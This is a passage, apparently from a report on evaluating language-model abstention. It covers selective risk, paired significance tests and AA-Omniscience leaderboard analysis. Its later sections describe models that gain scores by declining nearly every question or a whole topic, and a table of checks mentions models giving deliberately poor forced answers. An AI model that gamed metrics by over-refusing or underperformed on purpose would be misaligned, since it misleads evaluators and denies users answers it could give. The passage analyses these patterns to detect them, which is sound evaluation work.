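| Random withholding | 12 of 30 | 0 | 28 | 40.0% |
| Confidence filter | 24 of 30 | 0 | 16 | 22.9% |
| Abstention training | 24 of 30 | 4 | 12 | 17.1% |

For the trained model, the formula gives 57.1% − 5.7% − 34.3% = 17.1%. Both methods withhold the same number of initial errors, so the model's 5.7-point lead over the filter comes entirely from better answers.

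The arithmetic is exact, but G and D don't separate the two skills perfectly, because good choices about what to withhold can look like better answers. Suppose training corrects five answers and breaks five others, so that accuracy would stay the same if the model answered everything. If the model abstains on exactly the five it would now get wrong, the formula credits it with five corrected answers. It also counts the five abstentions as mistakes, because the starting model had those questions right.

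### Results for three models and three question sets

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL on each of three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). They then filtered the untrained models' answers to the same coverage, using three confidence scores. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and question set, with an abstention reward of 0.

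| Method | Withheld answers initially wrong | Net gain from corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: token probability | 59.5% | None |
| Filter: model judges its own answer | 74.8% | None |
| Filter: semantic entropy | 84.6% | None |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

TruthRL seems much better at deciding when to abstain compared with the weakest score, but no better compared with semantic entropy. It still had a lower average selective risk, 26.9% versus 31.3%, because it gave better answers.

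Methods that are nearly equal on average can still differ in ways that matter at low coverage, because the formula multiplies D by (1 − c) ÷ c. This factor is about 0.4 at 73% coverage but 4 at 20%. The next table breaks down TruthRL's advantage over semantic entropy in three of the nine settings, calculated from the published figures. Values are in percentage points of selective risk, and positive numbers favour TruthRL.

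| Setting | Coverage | From answers | From choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 43.4% | +9.1 | +0.7 | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 72.7% | +6.1 | −0.2 | +5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.1% | +1.2 | −4.2 | −3.0 |

In the last row, 89.0% of the answers TruthRL withheld were initially wrong, compared with 90.0% for semantic entropy. That one-point difference raised TruthRL's selective risk by more than four points, and this was the only setting in which the semantic entropy filter had the lower selective risk.

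If better answers explain TruthRL's lead, a model trained only to answer correctly should do as well once its answers are filtered. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a filter that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. At the same coverage as the TruthRL models, the filtered models had lower selective risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and their risk was 1.5 points lower on average. That average depends heavily on Qwen3-8B, where the risk was 5.1 points lower; on the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher. The results are therefore good evidence that separate training and filtering can match TruthRL, but weaker evidence that they beat it.

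The ranking can also depend on the coverage at which the evaluator matches the systems. In another test on Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues filtered TruthRL's answers to lower its coverage. On Natural Questions and PopQA, filtered TruthRL sometimes did better than their method at low coverage but worse near TruthRL's original coverage. Filtering can't raise coverage, because the model gives no answer to the questions it declines.

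### Testing whether a difference is real

Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on PopQA, each system answered about 1,800 questions. If the two sets of answers were independent, the three-point gap would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so its statistical significance would be borderline.

Independence is usually the wrong assumption, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between two models' scores on each question and finding the standard error of those differences. This is equivalent to:

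SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

If both models' scores have the same standard error and a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the standard error of the difference by 29%.

This works directly for accuracy, the overall wrong rate and the net score, which give every question a value for both models. Selective risk is harder to compare, because a question that only one model answers counts in only one of the two denominators. Medical statisticians face the same problem when comparing how often two tests' positive results are right, since the tests are positive for different patients. *Compbdt*, a program for such comparisons, describes several formulas for making them.

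The paired bootstrap described earlier for AURC is simpler. The evaluator compares both models on each draw of questions and records the differences in coverage and selective risk, which gives an interval for each difference.

*COVER* (2026), which studies systems that classify sleep stages, uses this method but draws people instead of questions. If a system answers nothing in a draw, that draw counts toward the interval for coverage but not the one for selective risk. In a matched comparison, the evaluator should match coverage again in every draw.

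Resampling should keep related questions together, because treating them as independent can make the standard error too small. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the shared passages.

One run per model is often not enough to compare two models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) warns that a model's score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the effect of which questions are in the test, and finds that the variation between runs is usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models near 50% accuracy can detect a difference of about 11 points, and a paired one about 8. Combining pairing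 with averaging over many runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

Lowering the randomness of the model's output is a poor substitute for repeated runs because, Miller warns, it can change the model's behaviour and make scores vary more between questions. When measuring abstention, the evaluator should keep all runs of a question together in each draw, since a model may answer in one run and decline in the next.

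Comparisons of training methods also need repeated training runs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained each system three times. Making the reward depend on the stated threshold raised the score by 0.051 and 0.075 in two runs but lowered it by 0.019 in the third. The paper therefore resampled training runs as well as questions to compute its intervals, and the interval for this change included zero. The paper's learned selector beat the confidence filter on TriviaQA in all three runs, by an average of 0.018, with a 99% interval from 0.010 to 0.026. The paper used 99% intervals because five comparisons were planned.

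Leaderboards involve many more comparisons. Chandrahas reanalysed the accuracy of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models.

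A claim that two systems are equal needs its own test, because an interval for their difference may include zero only because it is wide. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets limits in advance on how large a difference can be and still count as none. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. For the share of withheld answers that were initially wrong, the limits should be tighter at low coverage, because at 20% coverage a one-point limit would still allow a four-point difference in selective risk.

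### Better on both axes, or on only one

If one system has higher coverage and lower selective risk than another, it is the better choice at every error penalty for which either system is worth using. With an error penalty of L, the penalised score is coverage × [1 − (1 + L) × selective risk]. When the bracket is positive for the better system, both factors are larger for that system, so it scores higher. When its bracket is negative, both systems score below zero, and declining every question would be better than using either.

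A system with higher coverage and lower selective risk than another can still give more wrong answers. With 90% coverage and 10% selective risk, a system gives 9 wrong answers per 100 questions, while one with 50% coverage and 12% selective risk gives 6. The first system is also not necessarily better at abstaining, since it may just be more accurate across all the questions.

The comparison between the learned selector and the confidence filter on TriviaQA avoids that second problem, because both chose from the same candidate answers. The selector raised average coverage across the 65% and 85% thresholds from 20.2% to 30.9%, and lowered selective risk over all released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. But nearly all of the extra coverage came from the 85% threshold, where the filter released answers to only two of 2,000 questions. The clearest evidence that the selector chooses better comes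 from the 65% threshold, where coverage was almost the same (40.2% for the filter and about 41% for the selector) and selective risk fell from 23.0% to 16.2%.

More often, the system with higher coverage also has higher selective risk. The counts of right and wrong answers may still settle the comparison. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, identify three cases in which one system wins whatever errors cost, provided that an abstention costs no more than an error:

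- Both withhold equally many answers, and one gets more right.
- Both give equally many right answers, and one gives fewer wrong ones.
- Both give equally many wrong answers, and one withholds fewer.

The second case occurs in the results of Robertson and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama is better at any penalty above zero for wrong answers, despite its lower coverage, because Gemma answered more often but made more errors and gave no more correct descriptions.

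A system that gives more right answers and no more wrong ones is better whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. If it gives more of both, the choice depends on the penalty. The second model in the opening example gives 67.05 more right answers and 7.95 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 8.4 times the credit for a right one. If it also has confidence scores, the evaluator can use them to cut its coverage to 5%, the same as the first model's. If its selective risk there is below 1%, it outperforms the first model at that coverage, and an operator can still raise its coverage when errors matter less.

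## What published scores show about frontier models

Developers and testing companies rarely publish confidence scores with their results for frontier models, the most capable ones available. Leaderboards usually give only a few totals per model, but readers can still use them to work out how often a model is right, how often it is wrong and what penalty for wrong answers would change a ranking. AA-Omniscience works well for this because Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, hallucination rate and a net score for each model it tests, and readers can calculate the share of wrong answers from any two of these figures.

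### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The topics cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it first asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, then narrowed the question to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. Each answer is short and exact, such as a name, date or number. The researchers also tested the questions on models from several developers to make sure the set was hard, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often a model is wrong in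 everyday use.

Models answer once, without documents or search. Under the prompt's instructions, admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but the prompt doesn't include the penalty for a wrong answer, so the test falls between a closed rubric and an open one. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure follows the instructions as well as one that answers when it is 50% sure, but the second earns the higher net score.

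### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Version 1.1 followed in October 2026, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. It also dropped the 600 questions it had published with the first version, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors.

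Removing easy questions lowers a model's accuracy and net score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model answers 4,200 of 6,000 questions correctly, answers 900 incorrectly, and declines 900. Its accuracy is 70% and its net score is 55. If the evaluator removes 1,500 questions the model got right, its accuracy falls to 60% (2,700/4,500) and its net score to 40. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because correct answers don't enter that calculation, but adding or correcting questions can change it.

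The top net score was 44 on a September leaderboard for version 1 and is now 67 on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on version 1.1, so the best models have probably improved, but the 23-point difference doesn't measure by how much.

The company again published a sample of the questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The public sample is therefore a good substitute for the full test. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on the public ones.

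Scores also changed within version 1. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a net score of 40, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* put its hallucination rate at 55%. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the same model with an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which give a net score of 43. Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate also rose, from 50% when Artificial Analysis (2026) first reported it in July to about 62% on a later Artificial Analysis board, as calculated from the listed accuracy of 61% and net score of 37.

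The most likely cause is the new grading model that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in August, although rerunning the test could also have contributed. For Fable 5, the June figures imply that about 61% of answers were right and 21% wrong, compared with 65% and 22% in September. Since the share of wrong answers hardly changed, the hallucination rate rose mainly because fewer responses counted as partial or declined, which shrank the rate's denominator. Rates from different months can therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the model, even when the questions are the same.

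### The board in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, run at three levels of reasoning effort, holds the top three places for both net score and accuracy. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Setting | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 67 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Extra high | 65 | 78% | 13% | 59% |
| High | 64 | 77% | 13% | 57% |

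The remaining 9% or 10% of responses were partial answers or abstentions. Because the published scores are rounded, the true hallucination rate at the max setting could be from 51% to 63%. The choice of questions adds a standard error of about 1.2 points to each net score, so max's two-point lead over extra high could be due to chance.

Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. Fable 5.2's rate is 57%, about 14 times Argon's, but the rate covers only questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. For Fable 5.2, those are 21% of the questions, so it gives wrong answers to 12% of all questions. Treating 57% as the chance of a false answer would overestimate that chance almost fivefold.

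The company's overall Intelligence Index doesn't use the net score. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%, which can lower a model's score when it learns more answers. At the max setting, Fable 5.2 gets 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.14 for not hallucinating, or 10.04 in total. If it learned the answers to 1% of the questions that it used to decline, its accuracy would rise to 80%. It would give no more wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise to 60% (12/20) because it would decline fewer questions, and its total would fall to 10.00.

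### Where Gemini 4 Argon overtakes Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2 leads when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (L = 1). The crossover formula gives the penalty at which Argon would draw level, but it requires Argon's accuracy, which the board's headline summary omits because it lists only the top three models on each measure. The other figures still put an upper limit on that accuracy. If Argon's accuracy is a, a hallucination rate of 4% means it is wrong on 0.04 × (1 − a) of the questions. Its net score can't be above 64, the third-highest on the board, so its accuracy is at most about 66%.

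| Argon's accuracy, if | Argon's wrong answers | Crossover penalty | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 48% | 2.1% | 3.1 | 76% |
| 60% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 65% |
| 66% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 55% |

At 48%, for example, Fable 5.2 gives 31 more right answers than Argon per 100 questions and about 10 more wrong ones, so their scores are equal at a penalty of 31/9.9, or about 3.1. About 76% of Fable 5.2's additional answers are right, so they are useful only in an application that accepts answers with that chance of being right. The scores per 100 questions change with the penalty as follows.

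| L | Required confidence | Fable 5.2 | Argon, at 48% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 42 |
| 4 | 80% | 31 | 40 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 29 |

At L = 9, Fable 5.2 would score lower than if it declined every question, while Argon would score above zero at any accuracy over about 26%. Argon is therefore the better choice at every accuracy in the first table for a user who needs 90% confidence, and Fable 5.2 is better for a user who would accept an even chance. Between those levels, the choice depends on Argon's exact accuracy.

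### From three positive scores to a lead of 67

At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 were the only models of 36 with a net score above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon became the fourth, out of 40 models. The next table tracks the leader on version 1, using the leaderboards that Jackson and colleagues and their company published over the following months. The shares of wrong answers are calculated.

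| Period | Leader | Net score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 5 | 36% | 31% |
| After the launch | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53% | 40% |
| First half of 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55% | 22% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65% | 22% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (high) | 44 | 65% or less | 22% or less |

GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by one point in September, which is too small a gap to separate them. Fable 5.1 scored 43 and had the highest accuracy on that leaderboard, at 67%, according to Jackson and colleagues.

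Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, the net score rose by about 39 points, with about 31 coming from additional right answers and only 7 from fewer wrong ones. Over the same period, the hallucination rate of Anthropic's highest-scoring model rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 73% for Fable 5.1, though Opus 4.8, released between them, had a rate of only about 36%. The change of grader may explain part of that rise, but the figures are also consistent with a weaker tendency to abstain, since Fable 5.1 attempts 93.4% of the questions.

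### Accuracy and restraint within one developer's models

Comparing two models from the same developer shows that accuracy and restraint can each improve without the other.

| Pair | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% to 55% | 40% to 22% | 16 to 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 65.4% to 67.2% | 22.0% to 23.8% | 43 to 43 |

The Google figures come from a leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one fewer right answer per 100 questions than its predecessor and 18 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better model at almost any penalty for wrong answers. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its hallucination rate fell by 38 points. Google evidently made the model much more likely to abstain, with almost no loss of correct answers.

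Anthropic's Fable 5.1, by contrast, answered more questions than Fable 5 and got about half of the additional ones right, which raised both its accuracy and its rate of wrong answers by 1.8 points. The crossover is therefore at L = 1, where the two models tie on net score, but Fable 5.1 is better for a user who needs less than 50% confidence and worse for one who needs more. Opus 5 had already moved in the same direction in July, with accuracy 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's and a hallucination rate 14 points higher.

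OpenAI's models became more restrained during 2026. GPT-5.5 at its extra-high setting had the highest accuracy on its leaderboard, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it answered about 37% of the questions wrong. GPT-6 Astra answered at most 22% wrong. The size of this drop is uncertain because the grader changed in August, but it is much larger than the change in Fable 5's wrong answers over the same months.

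Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were more accurate but not consistently less prone to hallucinate. Llama 3.1 405B outscored larger versions of Kimi K2 at launch because its hallucination rate was only 51%. These results suggest that a model's knowledge depends heavily on its size, while its tendency to abstain rather than guess depends more on how its developer trains it.

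### Agreement with other tests

Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, described earlier, provides an independent check because it included some of the same models. The table converts the experiment's closed-rubric results to the Artificial Analysis definition of hallucination rate and compares them with AA-Omniscience results, using figures for Gemini 3 Pro from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article in The Batch.

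| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 97% | 54% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 86% | 39% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 92% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude Opus | 37% | 48% | 36% | 48% |

The last row compares Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with Claude 4.1 Opus on AA-Omniscience, and the GPT-5 versions may differ too. The pattern is still mostly the same on both tests. Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly and rarely declined, while the Claude models answered fewer correctly and abstained much more often.

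Grok 4 is the exception, with a hallucination rate 28 points lower on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA. The prompts may explain this. The SimpleQA questions included no instruction about abstaining, and Grok 4 gained the most of any model when Kalai and colleagues stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. A model with a moderate hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience may therefore still guess freely when a user asks a question without giving instructions about abstaining.

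SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues' corrected version of SimpleQA, and AA-Omniscience show similar results for accuracy but different results for reliability. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 score on SimpleQA Verified. It also had the third-highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience at launch, but Jackson and colleagues found that its hallucination rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku and its net score was not above zero. The F1 score does not reveal this problem because it penalises wrong answers too lightly.

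OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, described at the start of this report, also shows that accuracy and restraint can change independently. The GPT-5 system card lists their hallucination rates as 75% and 26%. The comparable figure for Fable 5.2 is 12%, not 57%, though the questions were different. On UtilityBench, Gemini 3.6 Flash was more cautious than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with the low hallucination rates of Google's newest models.

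### Search, effort settings and fallback models

Many deployed systems can look facts up, so a test without search can greatly overstate their error rates. In do Rosario and colleagues' test, described earlier, 34% of a model's answers were right without documents, compared with at least 97% for the products that had them. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs knowledge to search well. In their example, a model asked about MCP may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" if it doesn't recognise the abbreviation. This is a good reason to measure knowledge, but a closed-book error rate is still not an estimate of the error rate with search.

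The board also ranks models at different reasoning settings. Fable 5.2 leads at its max setting, while Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% hallucination rate was measured at medium. More reasoning doesn't always raise the score, since GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high and 43 at extra high. It can also cost more, as Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many output tokens at max as at low across the whole Intelligence Index. Buyers therefore need the score for the setting their product will use.

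Anthropic's scores can include answers from an older Claude model, which takes over when a safety filter flags a question. In June, this happened on about 8% of the Intelligence Index tasks, mostly scientific questions from tests that included AA-Omniscience. For Fable 5.1, the older models produced about 4% of the output tokens across the index. Neither figure gives the older models' share of AA-Omniscience answers. If they answered 4% of the questions in Fable 5.2's run, its accuracy on the other 96% would be between 78% and 82%, so the effect on the overall ranking would be small. The effect could be larger in biology or chemistry.

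Overall scores can hide differences between subjects even without a fallback. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

### One operating point per model

The crossover between Fable 5.2 and Argon is based on how the models behaved on this test, but an operator might be able to make Fable 5.2 more cautious. Under the earlier assumption that Argon gets 48% right and 2% wrong, and ignoring partial answers, Argon answers about 50 of every 100 questions, while Fable 5.2 answers 91 and gets 12 wrong.

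To match Argon's 50% coverage, an operator would have to withhold 41 of Fable 5.2's answers. Withholding them at random would leave about 6.6 wrong answers among the remaining 50, while using a perfect confidence score to choose them would leave none. Argon gave two wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 would be more reliable at this coverage if its confidence scores left fewer than two. The published results aren't enough to determine whether they would.

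The results also cannot show how Argon would do at 91% coverage, because nobody outside Google knows how many of its withheld answers would have been right. Argon may be able to answer almost as many questions correctly as Fable 5.2 but abstain too readily, or it may have declined only questions it would have got wrong.

Confidence scores would settle the first question, and a second run that required an answer would settle the second. Artificial Analysis already asks models for a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer on HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, but reports only accuracy for that test. Asking for confidence on AA-Omniscience too would let it publish a risk-coverage curve for each model, although the added instruction could change how often the models abstain.

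## Checking whether a score was earned by declining broadly

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it declines mainly the questions it would get wrong, or just because it declines most questions. Summary scores often don't distinguish these cases, and on some metrics a system that never answers gets the best possible score.

### A system that never answers

The table shows how a model that declined every question would score on any test.

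| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage and accuracy | 0% |
| Overall wrong rate | 0%, the best possible |
| Hallucination rate | 0%, the best possible |
| Selective risk | Undefined |
| Net score | 0 |
| Abstention recall | 100%, the best possible |
| Abstention precision | The share of questions it would have got wrong |
| Over-conservativeness | 100%, the worst possible |

Zhang and colleagues trace such differences to how each metric scores an abstention. Accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, the overall wrong rate counts it as a right one, and the net score puts it halfway between.

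Composite scores can also reward declining to answer. Artificial Analysis gives up to 5 points for not hallucinating in its Intelligence Index. A system that declined every question would earn all 5, while Claude Fable 5.2 earns about 2.1.

When AA-Omniscience launched, a net score of 0 was enough for fourth place. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* later counted five models above zero, so a score of 0 would still have come sixth. The best models now score far above zero, but small ones often don't. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported net scores of −12 for MiniCPM5-2B, −53 for Qwen3.5 9B and −63 for gpt-oss-20b.

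### Small models with very low hallucination rates

MiniCPM5-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on two leaderboards for version 1 of Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience. Its net score was −1, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026).

These two figures leave almost no room for right answers. If a is the model's accuracy, then:

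a − 0.01 × (1 − a) = −0.01, so a = 0

Allowing for rounding, MiniCPM5-1B got at most about 1% of the questions right. It would have scored slightly higher by declining all of them.

Artificial Analysis calls abstaining "the more honest posture", and it is clearly better for users than what similar models do. Models of this size usually score between −70 and −89, so they answer at least 70% of the questions incorrectly. But declining nearly everything is no evidence that a model can separate the questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong.

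A user on the model's download page missed this distinction, asking why the model was beating Fable and Opus 5 with almost no hallucinations and calling it close to an ideal system for retrieving knowledge. OpenBMB, the Chinese group that developed the model, replied that a small model can get a high non-hallucination rate by often refusing to answer. It advised reading the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered.

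Abstaining may also have affected the overall rankings. Version 4 of the Intelligence Index gave the hallucination component a weight of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. If that weight still applied in May 2026, abstaining contributed about 6.2 of MiniCPM5-1B's 17.9 points. OpenBMB's previous small model scored 12.7 on the index and −85 on AA-Omniscience, so it could have earned at most 0.9 points from the same component. The difference, about 5.3 points, is as large as the new model's entire lead.

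Larger models can show a milder version of the pattern. Command A+ had the third-lowest rate on the earlier leaderboard, at 14%. A model with that rate and an accuracy of about 10% would get 13% of the questions wrong and give no full answer to the remaining 77%.

A change in net score can come mostly from declining more questions, even when the model also improves. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* lists results for two versions of a small model from Liquid AI. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, ignoring partial answers.

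| Version | Net score | Right | Wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B | −78.4 | 7.3% | 85.8% | 93% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | −24.7 | 8.7% | 33.4% | 42% |

If the older version had declined questions at random until its coverage was 42%, its net score would have risen to about −35. About 43 of the 54 points gained therefore required no skill at choosing which questions to decline. The other 11 are a real improvement, because the new version answered 8.7% of all questions correctly, while declining at random would have left the older version with 3.3%.

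### A test on which every abstention is right

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* includes a test of 100 TruthfulQA questions that counts every answer as a hallucination. A response is correct if it begins with the word ABSTAIN, so a program that always printed that word would score 100%.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
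| Instruction to abstain | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Automatic gate | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The gate averages three signals: agreement between repeated answers, stability when the question is reworded, and overlap with the supplied documents. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45. Without documents, the third signal is always 0, so the first two must average at least 0.675 for the gate to allow an answer. The gate's high scores therefore come partly from the missing documents, regardless of the model's knowledge.

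The paper describes this only as a test of whether a method enforces abstention. The results show that GPT-3.5 Turbo often didn't follow the instruction, but they can't show whether a method would still allow good answers.

In a companion test, only ten of the 50 questions are answerable, so declining all 50 would give 80% accuracy and no hallucinations. That is better than any of the three models without an instruction (50% to 70%). Giving answerable and unanswerable questions equal weight corrects this, because declining everything then scores 50%, against 87.5% for GPT-4o-mini with the gate and 95% with both methods. But ten answerable questions are too few to measure excessive caution. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini declined one of the ten, which is consistent with a true rate of declining answerable questions anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

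### Declining a whole topic

A model can also decline broadly in one subject and answer freely in others. Suppose a test has 50 history questions, on which a model is right 80% of the time, and 50 chemistry questions, on which it is right 20% of the time.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
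| Decline all chemistry | 40 | 10 | 50 | +30 | 16.7% |

The second policy only requires the model to recognise chemistry questions, but scoring it against forced answers would also make it look discerning. If forced to answer, the model would get 40 of the 50 declined questions wrong, so abstention precision is 80%. Those 40 are among the 50 errors it would make by answering everything, so recall is also 80%.

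A confidence score can have the same weakness. Suppose the score is high for every history question and low for every chemistry question. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, there are 2,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer:

- In 1,600 pairs, the right answer is from history and the wrong one from chemistry, so the order is correct.
- In 800 pairs, both answers are from the same topic and tie, which counts as half.
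- In 100 pairs, the right answer is from chemistry and the wrong one from history, so the order is incorrect.

The AUROC is (1,600 + 400) ÷ 2,500 = 0.80. Within each topic every pair ties, so the AUROC there is 0.50, no better than chance.

Now compare a second model that would give the same 100 answers but chooses among individual questions.

| Model | History answered | History right | Chemistry answered | Chemistry right |
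|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines by topic | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines by question | 37 | 32 | 13 | 8 |

Both models give 40 right and 10 wrong answers and decline 50 questions, so their net scores, hallucination rates, precision and recall are identical. They differ only in their results by topic. The second model is right on 62% of the chemistry questions it answers, three times the accuracy it would have if it answered them all. Someone who asks only about chemistry would get some useful answers from the second model and none from the first.

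Declining a whole topic can still be a good policy. Avoiding chemistry prevents 40 errors and loses 10 right answers, so it helps whenever a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. An operator could send chemistry questions to a better model. Robertson and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of their benchmark, and they suggest that a model should tell users where to find reliable information when it declines. But the +30 is not evidence that the model can distinguish individual questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

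### How much the question alone gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well such shortcuts predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer a factual question correctly. They trained a small classifier on the output of a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which saw the question but nothing from Llama. Any success therefore had to come from patterns in the questions, such as topics on which Llama is usually right.

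On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.83. When the researchers split the data so that no topic appeared in both training and testing, its AUROC fell to 0.58. The table compares the predictor with two signals from Llama itself.

| Signal | Topics overlap | Topics separate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
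| Llama's confidence in a one-word answer | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The probe looks excellent when topics overlap, but it is only 0.06 better than a predictor without access to Llama. The one-word confidence score looks worst on the ordinary split and best on the separated one.

Seo and colleagues use the gap between the probe's score and the question-only predictor's score to measure the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This estimate is rough because the two scores can reflect overlapping information. The probe's fall from 0.89 to 0.70 is also ambiguous, since a probe trained on some topics may transfer poorly to others even if it uses no shortcut. The high question-only score is firmer evidence that an AUROC of 0.8 on a mixed test doesn't by itself show that a model knows anything about its own limits.

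### Checks and what each reveals

No single check catches every form of broad declining.

| Check | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and AUROC by topic | Whether the model avoids whole subjects, and whether its confidence is informative within them | Avoidance of groups narrower than the topic labels |
| Minimum coverage | Blanket declining | Declining one topic while staying above the minimum |
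| Answerable and unanswerable twins | Whether the model responds to the missing information or just to the subject | Whether it knows the limits of its memory |
| Forced answers on declined questions | How many right answers it withholds | Deliberately poor forced answers |
| Private questions | Training on the published questions | Broad declining that works equally well on new questions |

Reliable results by topic require many questions in each topic. With 40 right and 10 wrong answers, a useless confidence score can easily produce an AUROC anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 by chance. AA-Omniscience v1.1 averages only about 71 questions per topic across its 42 topics. An evaluator can get a steadier figure by comparing the confidence scores of right and wrong answers within each topic, then pooling those pairs across topics.

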